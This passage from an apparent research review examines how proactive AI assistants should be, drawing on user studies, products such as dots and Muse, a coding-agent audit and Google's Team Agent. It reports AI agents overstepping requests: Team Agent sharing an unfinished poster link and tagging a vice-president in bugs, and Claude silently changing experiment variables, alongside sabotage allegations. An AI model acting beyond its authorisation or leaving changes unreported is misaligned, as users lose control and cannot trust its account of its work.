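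Susak and colleagues then picked out the best designs, those that no other design beat on one rating without doing worse on another. Their average autonomy setting was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 2.5 on the five levels, halfway between approval (Level 2) and veto (Level 3), which Susak and colleagues round up to Level 3. There was a lot of disagreement behind this average too, as the best designs ranged from no support to full autonomy.

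On the other drives, the assistant stayed at one level, chosen by how proactive the driver appeared in a personality questionnaire. Fourteen people got the veto level and five got the approval level. Their ratings were high from the start, perhaps because a short questionnaire is a good way to choose a first setting, or perhaps because both levels suited the task. Nobody drove with a deliberately mismatched level, so the study can't separate these explanations.

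In interviews, one participant said that making a driver listen to a question and answer it was "a little dangerous". The same person worried that an assistant acting alone might choose a £2-an-hour car park when they wanted free street parking. A veto would partly solve this, but a driver too busy to object would still end up in the paid car park. Another participant wanted the assistant to ask, because they might prefer to stop right outside the building.

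### How often the assistant speaks

Most proactivity scales describe what an assistant may do and leave out how often it does it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, compared different versions of a programming assistant with 65 students. Each student wrote Python code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions:

- **Suggestions.** The assistant waited until the student had been idle for five seconds, then offered up to three suggestions. It left at least 20 seconds before offering more.
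- **Suggestions with preview.** This version could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code, and the student could accept or reject the change.
- **Frequent suggestions.** The assistant waited only five seconds between rounds, offered up to five suggestions at a time, and had less guidance on what to suggest.

| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
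|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent version improved the students' work about as much as the preview version, but far fewer students liked it, and several called it distracting or annoying. Students using the frequent version opened more suggestions than those using the standard version (9.5 per task compared with 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1), although these differences were not statistically significant. An evaluator who looked only at the finished code would have missed the problem, as would one who looked only at the level of proactivity, because all three versions made suggestions and left the decision to the student.

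The study is less informative about whether proactivity itself helped. The proactive versions could see the student's code and the ordinary assistant could not, so some of the improvement may have come from that access. One student found the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it could not see the code. A fairer comparison would use a reactive assistant that can also read the code. Comparing the three proactive versions with each other avoids this problem, but the frequent version differed from the standard one in three ways, so its frequency may not be the only reason people disliked it.

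Frequent interventions can be welcome if they are easy to ignore. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, the 16 participants received 1,100 interventions over 66 sessions, or about one for every minute of writing. Each appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Writers ignored 58% of the tags, but on average they rated their satisfaction with the system 8.2 out of 10 and its timing 7.9. One complained that a thought partner had stayed silent when it could have helped. The writers had chosen the partners and their triggers themselves, which probably made the tags more welcome.

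These results suggest that the acceptance rate is an unreliable measure of what people want. The writing partners had a low acceptance rate because most of their offers went unopened, but ignoring a tag took no effort, and writers could keep typing when they knew what came next. They ignored 64% of the tags that appeared after a pause in typing, but only 35% of those that appeared after they had selected some text. A pause can mean that a writer is stuck or just thinking, while selecting a passage is a much clearer sign that they want to work on it.

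### Help that can wait

Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios, some of which tested whether people would rather have help now or later. In one, the user has a limited AI allowance and needs eight points of it to finish a job application. The assistant could write up the user's work history for the next application straight away, which would leave only four points, or do it overnight after the allowance renewed.

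Participants accepted correct help that competed with their work 26.7% of the time and overnight help that needed revision 97.8% of the time. This gap exaggerates the appeal of waiting. The immediate help made the user's current task harder, so most people could be expected to turn it down. The overnight help also gave participants a different choice, between using an imperfect draft and making the material themselves, and most people would rather correct a draft than start from nothing.

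In a third comparison, immediate help needed only a ten-minute review and didn't threaten the deadline or the user's resources. Even so, 64.4% preferred the overnight version, but more than a third wanted the help now. One of them explained that they could correct the assistant midway if it went in the wrong direction, which they couldn't do while asleep.

### Respecting what the user asked for

The scenarios about trust tested whether an assistant followed the user's wishes about approval. When comparing two agents that did equally good work, participants chose the one that followed those wishes 88.3% of the time. Participants' own preferences made little difference. They chose that agent in 85.7% of cases when the fictional user's wishes matched their own, and in 90.6% when they didn't. People therefore seem to judge a level of proactivity partly by whether the user agreed to it.

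The week-long records show how trust changed as an agent's behaviour changed. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the second, fourth and seventh days.

| Change between ratings | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Respected the user's wishes, then ignored them | −1.86 |
| Ignored them, then respected them | +1.27 |
| Respected them both times | +0.17 |
| Ignored them both times | −0.44 |

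When an agent respected the user's wishes, ignored them once and then respected them again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43. Participants rated the last action highly for appropriateness (4.71), but one said there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior". The records covered a single simulated week, so they can't show whether trust would have recovered fully after a month.

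Participants in a study by Oh and colleagues were much more forgiving of agents that asked needless questions than of agents that acted without approval. They chose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about whether to ask first but left something out of the work, and one that did complete work but ignored those wishes. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% went to the agent that acted without asking, and the rest went to the one that asked a needless question but did complete work.

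Part of this difference may come from the study's design, because the obedient agent's work was always incomplete. When the agent asked first, the user could still fix the omission, but when it acted without asking, the incomplete work took effect. For that reason alone, a cautious person might reject the agent that acted without asking. Needless questions can also put people off. One participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice after the user had told it not to seek approval.

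### The case for confirmation as the default

These studies give designers a fairly good reason to make asking before acting the default for new users they know nothing about. Drivers gave their highest ratings to the assistant that inferred a lot and then asked. In the survey of car functions, people chose approval far more often than a veto or full autonomy. People who read about an agent's mistakes forgave needless questions more easily than actions taken without approval.

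The last finding probably matters most for choosing a default. If people disagree as much as the survey suggests, any default will be wrong for many of them, so it matters whether the assistant errs toward asking or acting. Someone who wanted it to act can answer a few questions and then change the setting, but someone who wanted to be asked may only find out about the setting after the assistant has sent a message in their name.

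Asking for confirmation is a poor default in some cases, though. "Would you like to hear the weather?" interrupts a driver about as much as the forecast itself, and a person who has just said they are hot may not want another question. In heavy traffic, answering may take attention that the driver can't spare. Asking first makes most sense for actions that nobody has mentioned and that are hard to undo.

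Asking for confirmation also isn't enough to make people want an assistant. The frequent version of the programming assistant never changed anything without consent, and most students still preferred to do without it. A confirmation step prevents changes the user hasn't approved, but frequent requests for confirmation still interrupt the user.

### Whether preferences shift with experience

People may also prefer confirmation because they are new to the assistant and can't yet know whether its guesses are any good. After a month of approving the same temperature every morning, they may find the question pointless. Zepf and colleagues think people may become more accepting of higher levels of proactivity as they see benefits such as time saved, but they leave the question open.

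Familiarity with a type of assistant may affect how much people like it. Several of the students who disliked proactive suggestions told Chen and colleagues that they already knew how to work with an ordinary chatbot. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, satisfaction rose by an average of 0.33 points with each session, or about one point between the first session and the fourth.

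But rising satisfaction doesn't show that the writers wanted a higher level of proactivity. The writing partners gained no new authority during the week and inserted text only when the writer asked. The writers may have been happier because they had learned to set the partners up better. They created 54 partners and used 35 of them in only one session, so there was a lot of trial and error. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether better setup made them happier or they just got used to the system.

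Experience could also make people want less proactivity. Some of the writers thought a button for generating text should not always be available, because they would be tempted to click it every time. One of the programming students worried that constant suggestions would keep them from properly understanding their own code. In the written scenarios, one unapproved act reduced trust more than a later good one restored it. If the same is true in real use, people could gradually let an assistant that occasionally oversteps do less on its own.

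It is plausible that preferences shift over time, but this is untested, because none of these studies measured which level the same people wanted at the start and again after long use. Confirmation could still be the default if preferences do shift. An assistant could begin by asking before it acts and let the user relax that rule for one function at a time. Evidence that people never change the setting, or that they relax it because they have stopped paying attention, would count against this approach.

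### What a long field study would need to show

A field study would have to give people an assistant with real control over their calendar, messages or car, and run for months. It would need that long partly because mistakes are rare. If an assistant acts once a day and gets one act in 50 wrong, a participant has only a 13% chance of seeing a mistake in a week, but an 84% chance in 90 days. Most participants in a one-week study would be judging an assistant they hadn't yet seen make a mistake.

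Researchers should randomly assign the starting level for each function, with some people beginning with confirmation and others with a veto, and then let everyone change it. If experience shapes preferences, the two groups should gradually converge on similar settings for the same function. If each group mostly stays where it started, the default is determining their settings, and designers shouldn't treat those settings as proof of what people want.

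Asking the same people about the same functions several times would also help to explain the 60% of variance that the survey did not explain. If their answers stay the same from month to month, they have firm personal preferences that an assistant could learn. If their answers vary, the assistant would do better to respond to the situation or ask.

Comparing participants' settings before and after a mistake would show whether trust recovers in practice and whether people restrict one function or the whole assistant. A user whose assistant books the wrong train might reasonably stop it from booking trains but still let it adjust the heating. The written scenarios couldn't show this difference because each record followed a single kind of task.

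Researchers would also have to check whether people still read what they approve. If participants consent to the method in advance, researchers could occasionally insert a harmless but wrong proposal and count how many people catch it. If approval rates rise while the share of errors caught stays the same, people have probably learned to trust good proposals. If they catch fewer errors, a higher approval rate would be a poor reason to let the assistant act alone.

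Finally, the participants would need to be more varied. The students and professionals in the trust study used language models at least four days a week, and all the writers used AI tools for writing. Older people and people who have avoided AI may prefer a different level of proactivity at first, and their preferences may change at a different pace.

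## What deployed assistants do unprompted

In September 2026, Meta released Muse and OpenAI released dots, personal assistants that look for useful work without being asked. Both companies say their assistants notice and prepare things on their own but need the user's approval before sending an email or spending money.

### What starts dots and Muse

A dot is an agent in ChatGPT with its own cloud computer. Users give it a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Much of what the dot then does is delegated work, which is reactive however long it lasts. For example, a user can have the dot watch listings for weeks to find an apartment within a certain budget.

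While the user is busy with something else, OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, read the connected apps with read-only tools and look for ways to help, which OpenAI calls "proactive research" (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the December announcement that extended dots to the Plus plan, gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user agrees, starts a refund request. Since late October, dots have also been able to text some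 US users updates that may be relevant to them.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that makes suggestions unprompted and relies heavily on memory, including details the user mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu for a dinner party, and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It also continues longer tasks after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or it needs approval.

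These examples come from the makers, so they naturally show the assistants guessing right. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) gives a user's account of early testing of both assistants. The messages he received included reminders to answer an email by a deadline and old emails relevant to a question in a current thread. Finding those old emails himself would have taken many minutes. He thought both assistants struck a good balance between being useful and being annoying or "creepy". Siegler is an investor and technology blogger who often writes about these products, so he may tolerate more messages from an assistant than most people would.

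He also gives a reason for proactivity other than saving effort, which is that unprompted suggestions show people what an assistant can do. Many people can't think of anything to ask an assistant that can do almost anything, and they stop using it after trying one idea from a friend. Suggestions help these new users, but the maker also has a commercial reason to send more messages than users need.

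### Where they stop for confirmation

Meta says that Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". Users also choose how much access Muse gets to each app, such as whether it can only read their mail or also send messages. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

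The word "sensitive" is vague. Sending an email or making a purchase clearly counts, but accepting a meeting invitation or renaming a shared file might not, even though either could cause trouble at work. Users can cover some of these cases in settings, but only the ones they think of in advance.

Both companies also use a second automated check. Any action that would connect Muse to the internet first goes to a separate agent called Sentinel, which can approve it or ask the user. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that Sentinel distinguishes between reading and writing. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before dots act, along with "Custom Rules" where users set their preferences. An automated check can stop a harmful action, but when it approves one without asking the user, that isn't confirmation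 in the sense used by the proactivity scales, because the user hasn't agreed to the action.

### Placing them on the scales

Neither assistant has a single proactivity level, because each does different things under different conditions. The table rates five of their actions on three of the scales for assistants. Neither company uses these scales, so the levels are inferred from the published descriptions.

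| Act | Du and colleagues | Kraus and colleagues | Zepf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dot prepares a forgotten invoice and sends it after approval | Level 4 | Suggestion | Level 2 |
| Muse suggests a menu for a dinner party | Level 4 | Suggestion | Level 1 |
| A dot texts an update that may be relevant | No clear level | Notification | No clear level |
| A dot spots a clash in a volunteer rota and helps to rearrange shifts | Level 4 or 5 | Suggestion or intervention | Anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4 |
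| A dot reads the user's apps to look for ways to help | Outside the scale | None | Level 4 |

The invoice is the easiest case to classify. The dot inferred a need from records, did the work and then waited. Drivers in Du and colleagues' parked-car study rated that combination highest.

In another of OpenAI's examples, the volunteer rota, "help" could mean that the dot shows the organiser a new rota, or that it writes to the volunteers and swaps their shifts. Keverenge's description is ambiguous in the same way, since it says a dot can "suggest or complete next steps". To assign dots a level of proactivity with any confidence, we would need to know which steps they complete without asking under the default settings.

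The most surprising result is for background reading, which counts as no action on Kraus and colleagues' scale because the user sees nothing, but belongs at the top of Zepf and colleagues' scale because nobody approves each search. Users give general consent when they connect an app, but that may be months before the dot opens a particular message, and the message's sender never consented.

Dots are also hard to place on Bui and Evangelopoulos's scale. They watch several apps, and OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement, describes them as continuously learning from feedback. Both are features of the top level, "situation-aware". That level also requires the agent to weigh the value of a message against the interruption and to consider staying silent. A well-chosen reminder could come from that calculation or from a simple rule about deadlines. Evidence of restraint,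 such as a log of things the dot noticed but decided not to mention, would be more useful for placing dots than more examples of good reminders.

### An audit of coding agents

Bui and Evangelopoulos looked for this kind of evidence in coding agents. In May 2026 they compared five deployed systems, two of them from the same company, Cursor. They graded each on their three-level scale and checked it against five criteria:

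| System | Level | Weighs the interruption | Can choose silence | Learns from each developer | Watches several kinds of context | Can reach the developer unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Background Agents | Reactive | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot Coding Agent | Scheduled | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Jules (Google) | Scheduled | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Cursor Automations | Scheduled | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
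| Claude Code Routines (Anthropic) | Scheduled | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |

All five could deliver a message without the developer opening a separate tool, but none had a documented way to judge whether the message was worth the interruption. Cursor Automations got partial credit for learning because it has a memory, although it was unclear whether the memory changed what it showed developers.

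The missing judgement matters because programmers take a long time to recover from interruptions. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite work by Meyer and colleagues (2024) in which developers interrupted while fixing a bug needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those working on architecture or security needed 30 to 60 minutes. Better timing is achievable, at least for short code suggestions. Bui and Evangelopoulos also cite a two-month trial by Al Awad and colleagues (2025) in which an assistant used feedback to decide how long to wait before suggesting code. Developers accepted 18.6% of the suggestions, up from 4.9%, and the assistant made 75% fewer wasted calls to the model.

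The audit relies on product documentation and press reports, and "No" means Bui and Evangelopoulos found no description of a feature. A company may well have built a filter for unhelpful messages without writing about it, particularly if the filter is a trade secret. The audit is therefore good evidence of what developers can find out before they choose a tool, but weaker evidence of how the tools behave. Bui and Evangelopoulos work at Google Labs, but they gave Google's agent, Jules, the same marks as GitHub's and Anthropic's agents.

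The sixth system graded, a reference design for "ambient agents" by the software company LangChain, reached the situation-aware level. It documents both staying silent and learning from feedback, so the idea was already public. But it is only a design, and it received only partial credit for weighing interruptions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was not among the five, and it has since gained more ways to start work. In September, OpenAI added a security service that reviews new code as developers submit it and prepares fixes for them to check. ChatGPT users can also now set an automation to run when something happens in a connected app, for example to write a summary whenever new information arrives in a channel. Both belong at the scheduled level because the user chooses the trigger in advance. Gizmodo reported earlier on code for a Codex feature called "Proactivity" that would let the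 agent create follow-up tasks for itself. That would be a bigger step because the agent would choose its own work.

Another, much smaller addition in October lets Codex suggest the user's next message in the text box after it replies. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, but the user still has to send it. By Bui and Evangelopoulos's standard this is reactive, because nothing happens until the user has written something. Still, the user didn't ask for the suggestion, and ignoring it takes almost no effort. The feature is on by default, which is easier to justify for a few words in a text box than for a message to the user's phone.

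### Developers' written rules

Developers also set how much initiative an assistant takes by default through the documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should share relevant information by default, even if nobody asked for it, but should act only within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do.

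Under the constitution, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user mentioned, but not necessarily fix them. In Oh and colleagues' scenario, a good agent finds a second defect and repairs it. Both agents infer that the user wants working code, but they differ in intervention depth because the first suggests and the second executes.

The constitution also discourages needless questions on longer tasks, since waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as making its choices clear and easy to undo while it continues with other work. It should be more careful before an action that could be destructive, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

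OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late-2025 versions, puts more emphasis on agreeing limits in advance. Under the spec, an assistant working on its own should keep to a scope of autonomy that covers which smaller goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must consult the user. This scope resembles a self-driving car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. Agreeing a scope in advance works for limits such as a maximum spend, but not for needs that neither the user nor the assistant foresaw, which proactive assistants are supposed to find.

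Rules like these describe intended behaviour, but they don't show how often a model does more than the user asked. The model may depart from them, particularly when a remark could be either a passing thought or an instruction.

### Google's AI teammate

An assistant that works for a whole team may also interrupt one person to benefit another. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which Google built and deployed to more than 20 of its own teams over five months. The agent joined the teams' group chats, documents and bug trackers through an account like a colleague's. It could answer requests, but it also filed bugs, scheduled meetings and created documents when it inferred from a chat that someone needed them.

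The agent produced more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people, 11 of them software engineers, from 11 teams. They had used the agent for between a week and five months. The researchers chose people with positive and negative opinions, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each one was. The interviewers worked at Google but had no part in building the agent, and its developers saw only anonymised quotations and the final findings.

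Several of the complaints concerned acts that would have been sensible in slightly different circumstances:

- The agent compared documents, took differences between older and newer versions for contradictions, and left comments asking people to correct them. Developers arrived the next morning to a pile of notifications, which one participant said "stole time" from many of them.
- It turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.
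- It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it took membership of the team to mean involvement in its daily work.
- When a participant told the team that a poster was going well, it posted a link to the unfinished poster.

In the last case, the agent had permission to open the file, and nobody had told it not to share the link. A colleague would probably have understood that "I can't wait to show you" meant "not yet". Access settings can't capture this kind of limit, because the same file may be fine to share a day later.

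Some participants liked the interventions a great deal. One, the same person who described the morning of unwanted comments, called the agent a "lifesaver". Another praised it for asking two people who were dominating a 1,500-person chat to move to a side thread. A third appreciated its suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting.

A suggestion similar to that last one annoyed someone else. The agent mistook her team's lively discussion for a disagreement and proposed that two people meet to resolve it. The two proposals were nearly identical and would have the same level on any of the scales. They differed in whether the conversation had stopped being productive, which the agent could not reliably judge from the number of messages.

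The agent was already asking for confirmation, so adding that step would not have solved this problem. One participant pointed out that proposing a meeting creates a "social obligation", since somebody then has to turn down a colleague in front of the team. That can look like a snub, whereas declining a personal assistant's suggestion usually takes a tap.

The complaints are consistent with Pei and colleagues' finding that when people reject unrequested help, it is mostly because it comes too early or goes too far. Google's study also shows that a mistake in a shared document interrupts everyone who follows the document, a burden that Pei and colleagues' annotators could not record. If a stray comment notifies 20 people and each spends three minutes dealing with it, the team loses an hour.

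Qadri and colleagues found that participants expected the agent to gradually earn the freedom to act. They recommend releasing proactive features in stages and warn that forcing people to adopt an agent makes them less willing to use it. Every member of a team had to consent before Team Agent joined, and teams could restrict its private messages to people who had agreed to receive them. Commercial products may not require as much consent. OpenAI launched dots off by default for Enterprise customers and turned them on by default two months later.

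### When unrequested changes look like sabotage

Users can at least see an unwanted comment, but an agent working alone on a large project can make dozens of choices without the user noticing. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that users who discover these choices later may think the agent damaged their work on purpose. He was responding to claims in November 2026 that Claude was secretly sabotaging people's projects, especially in machine learning.

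Anthropic had given some reasons for suspicion. It had announced that the way it trained its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, limited the model's progress in a few skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing language-model architectures. It had gone further with an earlier model, Fable 5, by restricting help with such work without showing users when it did so. It later reversed that policy after criticism. Breunig calls the policy a terrible decision and thinks it destroyed trust among AI researchers. But he considers the new claims unsubstantiated because he found no full records or repeatable experiments to support them.

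His alternative explanation is that people complain when an agent checks in too often, so developers train models to make assumptions and carry on. The agent then fills the gaps in its instructions with whatever is typical in its training, and produces more work than anyone can review. A user who agrees with its choices sees good initiative, but to one who disagrees, it "looks like ineptitude at best, sabotage at worst".

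Breunig had a similar experience while running some unusual experiments. An offhand remark or a question he meant to save for later would lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the run. Even an improvement can harm an experiment if it is unreported, because changing several things at once makes it impossible to tell which one affected the result.

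Du and colleagues' Level 3 assistant also acts on a passing remark, but it tells the driver what it has done. Claude made the same kind of inference but did not explain what it had done, so its behaviour falls outside their scale. An agent could keep its initiative and avoid much of the suspicion by listing every change it made beyond the request. Meta promises a similar record for Muse, covering everything it has done and plans to do.

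Breunig mostly solved the problem by instructing Claude to hold variables fixed and test one change at a time. He had seen the same behaviour in GPT and GLM models, and says it affects even models with their safety restrictions removed. This evidence fits overeager assistance better than deliberate sabotage by one company. But it is one person's experience, and it can't rule out other causes in projects he hasn't seen.

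His remedy requires users to specify whatever differs from the model's usual practice, and they often discover the difference only after something has gone wrong. He suspects that developers at the AI companies rarely notice this problem, since their own habits help determine what the model treats as normal. Someone doing ordinary web development may need almost no instructions, while a scientist using an unfamiliar method may need several pages.

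Asking the agent why it made a change can reveal a forgotten remark that prompted it, but Breunig warns against treating the answer as proof of a motive. A model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision. A record of what the agent read and changed, in order, is much better evidence, and rerunning the task without the suspect remark can show whether that remark caused the change.
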